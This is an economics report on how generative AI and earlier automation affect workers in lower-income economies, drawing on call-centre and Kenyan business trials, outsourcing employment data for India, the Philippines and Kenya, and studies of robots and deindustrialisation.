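*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) covers 5,172 agents who answer technical questions by chat for a large American business software company, working either for the company or for its subcontractors. Business Data Solutions' notes on the study, *Brynjolfsson, Li & Raymond — Generative AI at Work* (2026), put 89 percent of the agents outside the United States, mainly in the Philippines. The notes are a secondary source, but the figure is consistent with the paper's remarks about offshoring and night shifts timed to match American office hours. These agents do much the same work as Perlah, though they type instead of talking.

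The tool ran on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. It read each chat as it happened, suggested replies and linked to the company's technical documents. Only the agent saw the suggestions, and she could edit or ignore them.

The company gave 1,636 agents access to the tool in stages, mostly from autumn 2020 to early 2021, rather than by lottery as in a randomised trial. The researchers compared them with agents who didn't have it. Business Data Solutions describes the order of access as effectively random. But if managers had favoured agents who were already improving quickly, the tool would look more effective than it was.

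Agents with the tool resolved 15 percent more problems per hour. They finished each chat sooner, handled more chats at once and solved a slightly larger share of them. Less skilled and less experienced agents gained 30 percent. Agents who had the tool and two months' experience did as well as agents who had more than six months' experience but no tool. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

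Some of the improvement came from learning, because agents who had used the software still did better during outages than they had before they got it. The tool also made agents' English more fluent, especially outside the United States. Customers became more polite and asked for a manager less often, and fewer new agents quit.

These gains may not carry over to all customer service. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, where AI improved agents' interactions with customers but not the rate at which problems were solved. It also disrupted the work of the best agents. The American company's chats were long and technical, so a good suggestion could probably help more.

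### An AI adviser for Kenyan entrepreneurs

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial with 640 small business owners in Kenya, reported in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*. They recruited them through Facebook advertisements in 2023. The typical owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. Most sold food or clothes, farmed or offered computer services, and monthly profits ranged from about $15 to $340, leaving out the top and bottom 5 percent. More than a third already used ChatGPT every week, so the group was probably more comfortable with technology than most Kenyan traders.

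Researchers used a lottery to give 322 owners free, unlimited use of a WhatsApp assistant that ran on GPT-4. It answered each question with three to five suggestions, and owners could type a number to get more detail on one. The researchers had instructed it to tailor its advice to Kenyan businesses. When asked how to raise money, for example, it would suggest family or a *chama*, an informal savings group, rather than venture capital.

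The other 318 owners got links to ILO business guides, which people rarely read. Giving both groups something made it less likely that the AI group would report better results just to please the researchers. All the owners reported their revenue and profit in three surveys before the trial and were asked for the same figures four more times over the following two months.

The table shows the effect on a combined index of revenue and profit, with a rough equivalent in percent. The weaker and stronger halves are the owners who scored below and above the median before the trial.

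| Owners | Effect (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval | Approximate change in revenue or profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +0.05 | −0.06 to +0.16 | +3% to +4% |
| Weaker half | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | −8% |
| Stronger half | +0.19 | −0.02 to +0.38 | +15% |

The average effect could easily be due to chance, and it became −0.01 when the researchers trimmed extreme values more heavily. The interval in the table ranges from a loss of about 5 percent to a gain of more than 10 percent. The loss among weaker businesses is more certain than the gain among stronger ones, because the interval for the stronger half includes zero. The published article, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, puts the loss at nearly 10 percent and says strong businesses "may have benefited by over 15%".

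Researchers who compare enough subgroups will eventually find a difference by chance. Otis and colleagues reduced this risk by registering their comparisons in advance. They found no clear difference in two other planned comparisons, between men and women and between frequent ChatGPT users and everyone else. The gap between strong and weak businesses remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

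In an early draft, Otis and colleagues note that training by human instructors raises small firms' profits by about 10 percent but costs hundreds of dollars per person, whereas their assistant cost a few dollars. For an owner who earns $100 a month, a 4 percent gain is $4 a month, so even a gain that small could quickly cover the assistant's cost. But the trial was too small to detect such a gain reliably, and an average gain would not mean that owners in the weaker half benefited.

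### Why the weaker businesses did worse

Owners of weak businesses used the assistant about as much as owners of strong ones and got similar advice. Otis and colleagues trained a program to guess from an owner's questions whether the business was strong or weak, and it did no better than chance.

Weak and strong owners acted on different suggestions from the assistant. The average owner received about two dozen suggestions, of very mixed quality. Among weak owners, about 53 percent of those with the assistant mentioned discounts or advertising when they described recent changes to their business, compared with 41 percent of the control group. Strong owners more often used the assistant to find changes that suited their own business. One found another source of power for blackouts, and another began renting out gaming accessories in an internet café.

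Discounts can easily reduce profits. If a shopkeeper buys an item for 80 shillings and sells it for 100, a 10 percent discount halves her profit on each sale, so she has to sell twice as many to earn the same. The researchers had warned owners that the assistant could be wrong and encouraged them to think carefully about which advice to follow, but the weaker businesses still lost money.

This explanation is less certain than the result. In the early draft, Otis and colleagues argued that weak owners did worse because they asked about harder problems, such as losing customers to a cheaper rival. They later found no meaningful difference in the questions owners asked and replaced that explanation. The new one relies on owners' short written descriptions of how they changed their businesses. Weak owners may also have lacked the money to carry out better but more expensive suggestions.

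### When AI helps the least skilled

Many economists expect AI to be most valuable where experts are scarce. The call-centre study supports this, since the tool seems to have passed the best agents' habits on to beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite other experiments with the same pattern, including ones on business writing and a law exam. But the Kenyan trial suggests that advice can help people more if they already know enough to judge it.

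The difference probably has a lot to do with the task. A support agent has one problem to solve and can often see within minutes whether a reply worked. A shopkeeper has to choose between changing her prices, her stock or her location, and may not know for months whether she chose well. The tools also differed in when they gave advice. The call-centre software could offer no suggestion on topics where it had too little training data, whereas the Kenyan assistant was instructed to offer several strategies whatever the question.

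A better assistant might avoid some of this harm. The owners used GPT-4, which is now several generations old, after only a five-minute introduction. Otis and colleagues think that training the model on more relevant information, or giving the owners more training, might reduce or reverse the losses. A newer model could, for instance, ask for a shop's costs before recommending a discount. These changes might not work, but the 8 percent loss is evidence about a particular tool in 2023 rather than about AI advice in general.

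The Kenyan setting is more typical of lower-income economies. Far more people in these economies run a small business than answer chats for a foreign company, and few business owners have a supervisor to catch a bad decision.

### Output per worker and the number of jobs

An agent who resolves 15 percent more problems per hour can do the same work in 13 percent less time. Whether her employer then needs fewer agents depends on how much more support its customers want, as in the earlier call-centre example. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that their data don't cover wages, total demand for labour or the skills of new recruits. They think firms might respond by hiring more beginners, or by trying to build AI that replaces agents.

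Both responses are plausible in the Philippines. A tool that improves agents' English and shortens training makes it easier for an American company to send work abroad, including to countries with fewer fluent English speakers. But software that has learned how the best agents reply is a step towards software that replies by itself. The tool in the study needed a person to approve every message, while newer AI agents can handle some chats from start to finish.

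A person working with AI may not always add much, either. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 experiments, which found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than AI alone or the best human decision-makers. Employers have a reason to remove people from tasks that AI does better alone.

Even the fall in resignations could reduce hiring, because a centre that loses fewer agents has fewer to replace. Current agents have a better job and keep it for longer, while people looking for their first job may find fewer openings.

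Pay could also rise or fall. If beginners catch up in two months, the employer has less reason to pay extra for experience, so senior agents could lose some of their pay advantage. Beginners might earn more if the centre pays by results. Higher output per worker gives the employer more money, which it could keep or share with workers.

### Jobs outside the experiment

The call-centre study compared agents who had the tool with agents who didn't. If the company had halved recruitment because of AI, the comparison could still have shown a 15 percent gain, because people it never hired would be in neither group.

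Jobs can also disappear at other companies. For example, two call centres with 1,000 agents each might share a fixed amount of work. If the first adopts a tool that raises output by 15 percent, it could cut its prices and win 30 percent of its rival's work.

| Agents | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Centre that adopts the tool | 1,000 | 1,130 |
| Rival centre | 1,000 | 700 |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,830 |

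A study inside the first centre would find higher output and 130 more jobs, but the rival would have lost 300, so the industry as a whole would have lost 170. If the rival were in another country, that country would have lost jobs and gained nothing.

The Kenyan trial has a similar limitation. Otis and colleagues ruled out spillovers as an explanation for their results, but they surveyed only the owners in the trial. If a café with the assistant earns 15 percent more because customers leave the café next door, the street's total income does not rise.

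Researchers could give an AI tool to all the businesses in some towns and none in others, then compare the towns' total earnings, including those of people who never used it. This experiment would still miss the work lost if an American bank ended its contract with a Philippine call centre. To measure that loss, they would have to give an automated support system to some American companies and not to others, then compare how much work each group still sent abroad.

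## Outsourcing in India, the Philippines and Kenya

If companies in rich countries are using AI for work they used to send abroad, outsourcing firms should be among the first to lose staff. India and the Philippines have two of the world's largest outsourcing industries, and employment in both was still growing in 2025 and 2026, though more slowly than revenue. Kenya's industry is far smaller, but it is the clearest case of AI taking work away. Chatbots have destroyed much of the trade in writing essays for foreign students, and the new jobs labelling data for AI companies seem to pay much less.

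Most of the figures come from trade associations that want clients and investors to feel confident in the industry. India's are from a press release by Nasscom, the technology companies' association, titled *India’s tech industry continues to redefine AI-led transformation, efficiency and skilling* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *India's Tech Sector To Expand 6% To $315 Billion in Fiscal 2026* gives the workforce total from the same review. The Philippine figures come from the IT and Business Process Association of the Philippines (IBPAP), via SunStar's *IT-BPM eyes $42B exports, near 2 million jobs in 2026* (2026).

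Official reports aren't always more independent. NITI Aayog, the Indian government's think tank, wrote *Technology Services Reimagination Ahead* (2026) with a council that included the heads of outsourcing companies. For Kenya, the count of outsourcing jobs in allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) comes from the government, and the revenue estimate in The Standard's *How BPO sector can be a pillar of Kenya's next digital economy* comes from a state agency that promotes the industry.

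| | India (year to March 2026) | Philippines (2025) | Kenya (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 5.95 million | 1.9 million | 19,650 |
| Approximate share of all workers | 1% | 4% | 0.1% |
| Revenue | $315 billion | $40 billion | $270 million |
| Growth in workers | 2.3% | 4% | – |
| Growth in revenue | 6.1% | 5% | – |

India's industry earned $246 billion abroad, more than a quarter of the country's exports of goods and services. The Philippine industry accounts for more than 8 percent of GDP. IBPAP's count of 1.9 million workers is well above the usual figure of 1.3 million for Philippine business process outsourcing, probably because it covers more kinds of service.

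### India's software companies

Revenue per worker in the Indian industry rose by about 3.7 percent in the year to March 2026, but AI is not necessarily the cause. Revenue growth exceeded employment growth by almost as much the year before. According to Business Standard, revenue grew by 5.9 percent that year and the industry added 133,000 people, compared with 135,000 in the latest year. Higher prices or a shift towards better-paid work would also raise revenue per worker. Nasscom counts revenue in dollars, so a stronger euro raises the reported revenue of companies with European clients even if they do no more work.

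Rajesh Nambiar, the association's president, agreed that companies are hiring fewer people from university campuses as revenue and headcount diverge. He has good reason to present the industry as a generous employer, so his statement is more informative than the growth figures.

India's five largest IT companies are Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), Infosys, HCLTech, Wipro and Tech Mahindra. Together they added 16,055 employees between April and September 2026, up from 3,097 in the same months of 2025, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *Indian IT Giants Add 14,000 Employees In Q2* gives a higher total of 24,398, but its figures for the two quarters add up to 19,398.

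This looks like a strong recovery mainly because the previous year was so bad. TCS lost 19,755 employees between July and September 2025 (The Hans India, *Indian IT firms continue to hire despite AI-led automation*) and another 11,151 in the following quarter (The New Indian Express, *Indian IT firms hire freshers as automation trims overall workforce*). Its headcount has grown in each of the three quarters since, but in September 2026 it was 598,056, about 15,000 lower than in June 2025. Over the year to September 2026, headcount rose by 0.8 percent at TCS, 0.4 percent at Wipro and 0.2 percent at Infosys (based on figures in Financial Express, *IT hiring in Q2* and *TCS hiring rebounds, AI drives shift*).

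It isn't clear how many of the people who left TCS were forced out. Business Standard describes a decision to lay off nearly 20,000 people, but TCS told reporters that it had released only about 1,800 that year as a result of its review. About 13 percent of its staff leave every year, or roughly 20,000 a quarter, so TCS could have shrunk by that much just by not replacing them. However, it recorded 11.35 billion rupees of restructuring costs in the quarter when its workforce fell most, which suggests that it paid many people to leave.

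Companies and analysts disagree about how much of this is due to AI:

- Infosys said AI and automation let it deliver the same work with fewer people. It also sells AI services, so it benefits if clients believe this.
- Gaurav Vasu, who runs the research firm UnearthInsight, blames weak demand. He expects headcount at the big five to grow by 3 to 4 percent a year and revenue by 2 to 4 percent, so he sees little sign that companies need fewer people for each dollar they earn.
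- Neeti Sharma, who runs the staffing firm TeamLease Digital, says companies are laying off more people than they replace in routine maintenance, manual testing and technical support. She says hiring for AI, cloud and cybersecurity jobs is growing by about 16 percent a year, even though IT hiring overall has fallen by 3 percent. Her firm earns money by filling such jobs.

Vasu and Sharma could both be right, because AI can change which workers a company wants without changing the total much. Tougher American visa rules have also led Indian companies to use more subcontractors in the United States, which moves work out of India without automating it.

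Graduates have done better than accounts of AI and entry-level jobs usually predict. They made up 60 to 65 percent of the net increase in staff at the big five, and Sharma says the squeeze is worst for people with five to twelve years' experience. One possible reason is that AI tools help beginners catch up, as they did in the American software company's support centre, and beginners cost less. Infosys plans to hire 20,000 graduates this year and Wipro 7,500, about as many as last year. TCS may hire far fewer than the 42,000 or so it took on last year. Financial Express gives its target for this year as 25,000, a cut of about 40 percent, though it had already hired 24,000 by September.

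### Multinationals' own centres

Some of the work that Indian outsourcing companies have lost has gone to global capability centres, which are offices that multinationals own and run in countries such as India. The multinationals' own employees write software, do accounts or design products there. Nasscom calls these centres one of the industry's growth engines, and The Hans India credits them with easing the pressure on jobs. If a British bank moves a project from Infosys to its own office in Bengaluru, Infosys loses business, but AI hasn't replaced anyone and the wages stay in India.

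This helps to explain how the industry added 135,000 people in a year when its largest employer shrank by tens of thousands. It also means that the big five's figures, though the most frequent, are a poor guide to displacement. But the centres may not protect workers for long, since affiliates of foreign companies made the deepest cuts in the World Bank's study of South Asian job advertisements. Both findings can be true if the centres are growing in engineering and research while advertising fewer jobs in claims handling and payroll.

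### Call centres in the Philippines

The Philippine outsourcing industry added about 80,000 workers and $2 billion in revenue in 2025. Revenue per worker rose by only about 1 percent, which gives little sign that AI was replacing people on a large scale. In contact centres and business processing, the largest part of the industry, employment rose to 1.68 million and revenue reached $33.9 billion, according to *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026). These figures come from the Customer Xperience Association of the Philippines, which represents contact centres and denies that AI is displacing their workers.

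Some of the growth had other causes. IBPAP estimates that the global industry grew by about 3 percent in 2025, so the Philippine industry, which grew by 5 percent, was probably taking business from other countries. IBPAP also says that a new tax-incentive law and clearer rules on working from home persuaded multinationals to expand. A country can therefore gain jobs even while AI reduces the total amount of outsourced work, if its share grows fast enough.

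Expectations have become gloomier during 2026. IBPAP began the year expecting 70,000 more jobs, for a total of 1.97 million, and revenue of $42 billion. By June it was revising the forecast (Daily Tribune, *IBPAP to tweak IT-BPM’s growth forecast*, 2026). In July, *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reported that export revenue was still rising while employment growth slowed. In September, IBPAP's outgoing head, Jack Madrid, said the industry's strategy had moved from adding staff towards AI skills and more valuable work (Newsbytes.PH, *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push*, 2026).

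*2027年行業收入將達450億美元 IT-BPM行業靠AI實現增效不增人* (2026), an article in the Manila newspaper 菲律宾商报, forecasts in its headline that IT-BPM industry revenue will reach $45 billion in 2027, with AI raising output without adding staff. If revenue rose from $42 billion to $45 billion and revenue per worker stayed at its 2026 level, the industry would need about 140,000 more people. If the forecast is right, that is roughly how many jobs would not be created, though AI wouldn't be responsible for all of them because better-paid work and higher prices would account for some of the difference.

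The economist J.C. Punongbayan argues in *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (The Straits Times, 2026) that AI's effect can't be isolated from rising totals, and he worries about entry-level jobs. If fewer workers resigned, openings could fall sharply without any fall in employment. For example, if the share of the industry's 1.9 million workers who leave each year fell from 30 to 25 percent, there would be 95,000 fewer openings for school-leavers.

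### Kenyan essay writers

In 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, Kenya adopted a ten-year plan to move its graduates into online outsourcing. When the trade in essays for foreign students was at its height, it gave work to 40,000 or more people in Nairobi by researchers' estimates, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in The Next Web's *Kenya bet its graduates on gig work in 2022*. Rest of World reported in ChatGPT's first year that about 70 percent of Kenya's online freelancers offered writing or translation. One writer told its reporter that his monthly income had dropped from $900–$1,200 to $500–$800.

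The writers lost income, though few people would want to protect an industry that helps students cheat. The case for blaming AI is unusually strong because students can use a chatbot instead of ordering an essay, with no contract, restructuring plan or parent company to complicate the explanation. Interest rates matter much less here than in software hiring. Law enforcement might explain a small part of the fall, since England made selling essays to students a crime in 2022.

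The size of the loss is much less certain. Neither the estimate of 40,000 nor the writers' accounts come from official records, and people who have lost work may be more willing to talk to journalists. Benjamin Ngugi, a Nairobi writer with more than six years' experience, told People Daily that jobs had become very hard to get except from established clients, which suggests newcomers have lost most. Some writers now do a new kind of work, editing AI text so that it passes as human, but this will last only while teachers can detect unedited AI writing and software can't disguise it as well as people do.

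### Kenyan data workers

AI has also created jobs in Kenya. Data workers label photographs and videos, check chatbots' answers and review harmful posts, so that companies can train AI models or keep their platforms usable. Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing company, is one of their largest known employers, with more than 3,000 workers in Kenya in 2025, according to Fairwork (2025), an Oxford-based project that rates working conditions.

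Sama raised its lowest salary in Kenya to 30,805 shillings ($238) a month in August 2025. An essay writer still earning $500 a month would lose more than half of that income by taking a job at Sama's minimum. Fairwork found that Sama pays above the legal minimum wage but calculates a living wage without counting the cost of feeding a worker's family. Fairwork gave the company 3 points out of 10, down from 5 in 2023, partly because even people with several years' service had no permanent contract. The assessment rests on documents, meetings with managers and interviews with 32 workers, whom the researchers had to find themselves because Sama didn't give them access to its sites. The workers interviewed weren't a representative sample of the staff, and a company can score low because evidence is missing.

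Pay elsewhere seems to be lower still. A survey for WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) found that men earned an average of about 26,100 shillings a month from their main employer or platform, and women about 21,850. Two in ten men and no women earned enough to cover living costs and work expenses such as internet access. Only 57 people answered the survey. The Data Labelers Association, which campaigns for these workers, helped to run it while layoffs were making many of them anxious.

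Irregular work makes low pay harder to live on. AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* describes companies "benching" content moderators, which means suspending their pay but keeping them on call, so they can't easily take another job. Nabiswa's *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour* reports that in November 2026, more than 100 former outsourcing workers were seeking redress over their working conditions.

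In April 2026, Sama announced that it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi because Meta was ending its contract, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* (2026). That is more than a third of the 3,000 Kenyan staff in Fairwork's assessment, and nearly 6 percent of the outsourcing jobs that the government counts. Nobody involved has blamed automation for the layoffs. Meta said Sama didn't meet its standards, according to LiFO's *Εταιρεία στην Κένυα που συνεργάζεται με τη Meta απολύει πάνω από 1.000*, a Greek summary of the Guardian's report. Meta's decision came after newspapers revealed that Sama's staff had to label intimate footage from Meta's smart glasses.

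HapaKenya's *Meta ends Sama contract in Kenya amid legal turmoil & privacy scandals* (2026) suggests that Meta was retreating from a privacy investigation and from lawsuits seeking more than $1.6 billion. Whichever reason is right, a single foreign customer could remove a large part of a small industry within weeks. The Oversight Lab, which campaigns for the workers, says they had six days' notice. They were also looking for work at a bad time. Kenyan companies cut jobs in May 2026 for the first time in 15 months, as demand weakened and costs rose (Ndege, 2026, *Kenyan companies cut jobs after 15-month hiring streak*).

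Kenya's government is nonetheless counting on rapid growth. President William Ruto has promised a million jobs in digital services and says the country has already created 350,000, according to Pulse Kenya. That is nearly 18 times the official count of outsourcing jobs, so he must be using a much broader definition. The Cabinet adopted a national outsourcing policy in June 2026, according to Radio Generation's *Cabinet establishes AI committee, approves BPO policy to drive digital jobs*. The state agency forecasts that revenue will rise from $270 million to as much as $1 billion by 2030, which would require growth of about 30 percent a year.

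The agency also accepts that AI could automate up to 40 percent of the tasks in African outsourcing by 2030. Caribou and Genesis Analytics, consultancies that worked with the Mastercard Foundation, made a similar estimate. They found that junior jobs and jobs held mostly by women were the most at risk, and that only 10 percent of tasks were fully resistant to automation. AI can also reduce employment in Kenya before it automates any of these tasks, because some investors in African outsourcing are already more cautious, according to the consultancies' report.

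### Who gains when a client automates

A client can save money through AI in several ways, each with a different effect on the supplier's country. Suppose a client pays an Indian supplier $100, of which $60 goes to workers, $25 to other local costs and $15 to profit. AI can then do some of the work. The table shows how the original $100 is shared in each case, using invented prices for the AI.

| What happens | Workers | Other local costs | Supplier's profit | AI vendor | Client's saving | Stays in India |
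|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $60 | $25 | $15 | $0 | $0 | $100 |
| Supplier halves its staff and keeps its price | $30 | $25 | $35 | $10 | $0 | $90 |
| Supplier halves its staff and cuts its price | $30 | $25 | $15 | $10 | $20 | $70 |
| Client drops the supplier and buys AI | $0 | $0 | $0 | $40 | $60 | $0 |
| Client moves the work to its own Indian centre, without AI | $60 | $25 | $0 | $0 | $15 | $85 |

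Workers lose the same amount whether the supplier keeps the savings from AI or passes them on to clients, so an outsourcing company can do well while its employees lose out. Who keeps the savings matters more to the government, which can tax a local supplier's profit but not a foreign client's savings. Many of the largest call-centre operators in the Philippines are foreign-owned, so even the supplier's share may leave the country.

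Suppliers often have little reason to automate quickly. If a contract pays by the hour, halving the hours also halves the bill, so to profit from automation the supplier has to persuade the client to pay for results instead. Competition then pushes prices down, because a rival with the same tools can offer to do the work for less. Infosys's operating margin was 21 percent in the September 2026 quarter, and its finance chief said cost and efficiency measures had helped to hold it there. The steady margin suggests that the company was not keeping large new savings as profit, though the savings could have gone to higher wages or investment rather than lower prices.

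Suppliers earn some revenue from selling AI services. Angel One, an Indian stockbroker, reports that Infosys made $275 million from them, or 5.5 percent of its revenue, and HCLTech made $146 million, or about 4 percent. Nasscom estimates that the whole industry makes $10 billion to $12 billion a year from them. Some of this revenue may come from existing work relabeled as AI, and none of the figures subtract the contracts that AI made unnecessary. Investors seem to doubt that suppliers will gain overall. A sell-off in February 2026 cut the value of Indian IT companies by about $44 billion, though investors were also worried about weak demand at the time.

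Kenya's essay-writing trade is the closest real example of clients dropping their suppliers altogether. A student who once paid a writer in Nairobi can now use a chatbot that is free or costs about $20 a month. The student keeps most of the money, the AI company gets little or none of it, and Kenya gets none.

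## Earlier automation and lost industries

Machines in rich countries took work from lower-income economies long before chatbots did. Economists have studied industrial robots most closely. When an American factory installs robots, it may start making parts that it used to buy from Mexico. But if the robots make its products cheaper and sales rise, it may buy more Mexican parts than before. Estimates of how many jobs these economies lost to robots differ between studies.

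### American robots and Mexican jobs

Faber's *Robots and Reshoring* (2020) compared 1,805 local labour markets in Mexico between 1990 and 2015. He counted the robots that American companies installed in each industry, giving more weight to industries that relied heavily on Mexican imports. He then assigned the robots to places in Mexico according to where each industry's export plants employed people in 1990, before robots were common. A town that assembled car parts for Detroit counted as highly exposed, while a farming town without export plants counted as unexposed.

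American companies might have bought robots because Mexican workers were becoming scarce, in which case the job market would have affected robot use. To rule this out, Faber predicted American robot use from the spread of robots in nine European countries, which trade little with Mexico. He also checked that employment in the exposed places wasn't already on a different path between 1970 and 1990, and he controlled for Chinese competition, computers and the 1994 North American trade agreement.

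Robots installed in the United States had no detectable effect on Mexican employment in the 1990s, when there were few of them, but a clear one after 2000. Over the 25 years, in a Mexican area with average exposure, the robots lowered the share of working-age people in private-sector jobs by 0.43 percentage points compared with what it would have been without them. With about 62 million working-age Mexicans, that comes to roughly 270,000 jobs, or slightly more than one for every robot installed in the United States. Machine operators with little education lost the most.

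The national total of 270,000 lost jobs assumes that cheaper goods created few jobs elsewhere in Mexico. It also covers only wage jobs, because Faber left self-employed people out of his employment figures. A factory worker who started selling food on the street would count as a lost job, so some of the people affected were still working, probably for less pay.

Artuc, Christiaensen and Winkler (2019), in *Does Automation in Rich Countries Hurt Developing Ones?*, found that robots in the United States reduced Mexico's exports but not its total wage employment. One more American robot per thousand workers lowered the growth of Mexico's exports per worker by 6.7 percent. The actual increase between 2004 and 2014 was about half a robot per thousand workers, which implies a loss of 3.3 percent while exports per worker more than doubled.

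Manufacturing jobs still disappeared in places where robots could do much of the work, while places where robots could do little of it gained some. The estimates imply that a place lost manufacturing jobs if robots could replace more than about 20 percent of them. The average was 41 percent, so the estimated effect on the typical place was a loss, but one small enough that it could be due to chance. Artuc and colleagues calculate that they would have needed about 1,000 more local labour markets to detect an effect as large as the one they found for Mexico's own robots.

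Artuc and colleagues' result also looks better than Faber's because they measured exposure differently. Suppose two towns each have 1,000 workers and export only car parts, but export plants employ 20 people in one town and 400 in the other. Artuc and colleagues measured exposure by the mix of each town's exports, so both towns would be equally exposed. Faber used export jobs as a share of all jobs, so the second town would be 20 times as exposed. His method is better suited to finding job losses because it gives more weight to places where exports employ many people. Artuc and colleagues also used the export mix of 2004, by which time some of the most vulnerable plants may already have closed.

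### Two results for Colombia

Colombia is a simpler case because it had only 124 robots in 2016, so local robots can hardly explain any job losses. Kugler, Kugler and colleagues (2020), in *U.S. Robots and their Impacts in the Tropics*, used social security records to compare workers in industries and places more and less exposed to U.S. robots. They estimated that Colombia lost between 63,000 and 100,000 formal jobs because of the about 70,000 robots installed in the United States between 2011 and 2016.

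This estimate seems too high. It implies about one Colombian job lost per American robot, about the same as Faber's figure for Mexico, although Colombia sold only about a twentieth as much to the United States. The records also cover only formal work. Losses were smaller in places with more informal workers, which Kugler and colleagues take as a sign that informal work absorbs some of the shock.

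In *US Robots and their Impacts in Developing Countries* (2025), three of the four researchers, Kugler, Kugler and Rodrigo, followed 2.9 million individual workers from 2009 to 2016. They found that workers in highly exposed industries earned about 1.4 percent less over seven years than workers in industries with little exposure. They found no significant effect on the number of years in which people had earnings. Workers who changed employer within their industry avoided the loss, while those who had to change industry lost the most.

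The newer study gives better evidence of what happened to people who already had formal jobs. However, it can't include school-leavers whom exporters would otherwise have hired, and hiring fell in the exposed industries. The 1.4 percent loss is modest, but robots in another country caused it, and workers in Colombia could do nothing to prevent it.

### Factory jobs that peaked too early

Robots are one part of a longer decline in the opportunities that manufacturing offers poor countries. As countries grow richer, the share of their workers in factories usually rises and then falls. Dani Rodrik (2016), in *Premature Deindustrialization*, found that this peak now comes earlier and at a lower level. Factory employment in Britain, Sweden and Italy peaked when income per person was around $14,000 in 1990 prices. In India and many African countries, it seems to have peaked at around $700.

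Rodrik blames technology and trade together. When machines make manufactured goods cheaper, a rich country needs fewer factory workers but can produce as much as before. A small developing country has to sell at the world price, so its factories earn less per shirt or radio even if they haven't bought the new machines. Some close, and the country loses both output and jobs. Countries whose factories improved quickly enough to compete, mostly in Asia, avoided this, while Latin America did especially badly.

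The peaks may not be final, because Hagen Kruse and colleagues (2023), using more recent data, found that manufacturing's share of employment had been rising again in much of sub-Saharan Africa and parts of Asia. Much of the African growth was in small, unregistered firms, which seldom raise productivity the way export factories do. So Rodrik's worry about growth still applies, even if he identified the peaks too early.

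Factories mattered so much because they could employ people with little schooling, sell to the whole world and learn from foreign buyers. When factory jobs became harder to create, many economists suggested services as a replacement. Call centres and software companies can also sell to the whole world, but they need more educated workers, and their jobs are the ones generative AI can do best.

The World Bank warns of "premature de-professionalization", in which the share of people in highly skilled services would peak earlier, at a lower level and at a lower income than in today's rich countries. This would happen if AI raised output per worker faster than demand grew. More people would then work in low-skilled services, and families would have less reason to pay for university.

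No study has yet shown this happening across a whole country, and the World Bank presents it as a risk. It also concerns a fairly small part of the service economy. Most service workers in lower-income economies sell food, drive, clean or cut hair for local customers. Rodrik and Rohan Sandhu (2024) argue that governments should concentrate on making this kind of work more productive, because most new jobs will be there. AI that helped shopkeepers manage their stock would support that strategy, even if AI also closed call centres. But shops and taxis can't bring in foreign currency the way export services do.

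### India's textile industry

India's loss of its textile trade shows how much more harm foreign machines can do to a country under foreign rule. In the early eighteenth century, India was one of the world's main exporters of cotton cloth. By the middle of the nineteenth, it had lost its export market and much of its home market, mainly to Britain (David Clingingsmith and Jeffrey Williamson, *Deindustrialization in 18th and 19th Century India*, 2008). The historian Paul Bairoch estimated that India's share of world manufacturing fell from about a quarter in 1750 to less than 3 percent in 1880. Much of that fall came from manufacturing growth in other countries, so it exaggerates how much Indian production shrank.

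Clingingsmith and Williamson think the causes of India's industrial decline changed over time. Until about 1810, they mainly blame events in India. The Mughal Empire was breaking up, droughts became more frequent and farms produced less, so grain became more expensive. Weavers spent most of their income on food, so their wages had to rise, and Indian cloth lost some of its price advantage. After 1810, British factories made cloth so cheaply that Indian producers couldn't compete, while better prices for crops drew workers into farming.

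Other historians give British rule more of the blame. Britain banned most printed cottons in 1721, decades before it had cotton factories, and later charged high duties on Indian cloth while British cloth entered India almost freely. After the East India Company took control of Bengal, its agents forced many weavers to sell to it below the market price. In 1896, the colonial government taxed cloth from India's modern mills to cancel out the small duty on British imports.

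Machines made British cloth cheap, and colonial rule helps explain why India couldn't respond as other countries did. The United States protected its young textile industry with tariffs. Réka Juhász (2018) found that the parts of France that Napoleon's blockade shielded most from British competition built more mechanised spinning capacity. This is good evidence that temporary protection can work, although France had engineers and access to the new machines. Nobody can know whether an independent India would have done as well.

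British machines destroyed most of India's hand spinning, which had given many women an income. Handloom weavers did better because they could buy cheap machine-made yarn, and the historian Tirthankar Roy argues that a large part of their trade survived. Indian investors opened cotton mills in Bombay from the 1850s, using British machinery, and later exported yarn to China. By then, several generations of textile workers had lost their trade.

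### When technology sent work abroad

Cheaper communication had the opposite effect. An American bank couldn't have used a call centre in Manila when international calls cost dollars a minute. As calls and data links became cheap, companies moved work to wherever educated people would do it for less. Indian software exports earned roughly $100 million in 1990, a tiny fraction of what the country's technology industry earns abroad today. Caroline Freund and Diana Weinhold (2002) found that when internet use in a country grew by 10 percent, its service exports to the United States grew about 1.7 percentage points faster. This correlation doesn't prove that internet use caused the growth, but it fits the industry's history.

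Robots haven't always brought production back to rich countries. An earlier study by Artuc and other colleagues found that robots in rich countries increased imports from developing countries on average, though Faber points out that this didn't hold for the United States. According to Artuc and colleagues, surveys in several European countries found that only about 4 percent of companies had moved any production back between 2010 and 2012, and offshoring was still much more common. Adidas, Faber's own example of reshoring, built highly automated shoe factories in Germany and Atlanta that employed about 160 people, compared with more than 1,000 in a typical factory abroad. In 2019 it announced that it would close both and use some of the technology at its suppliers in Asia.

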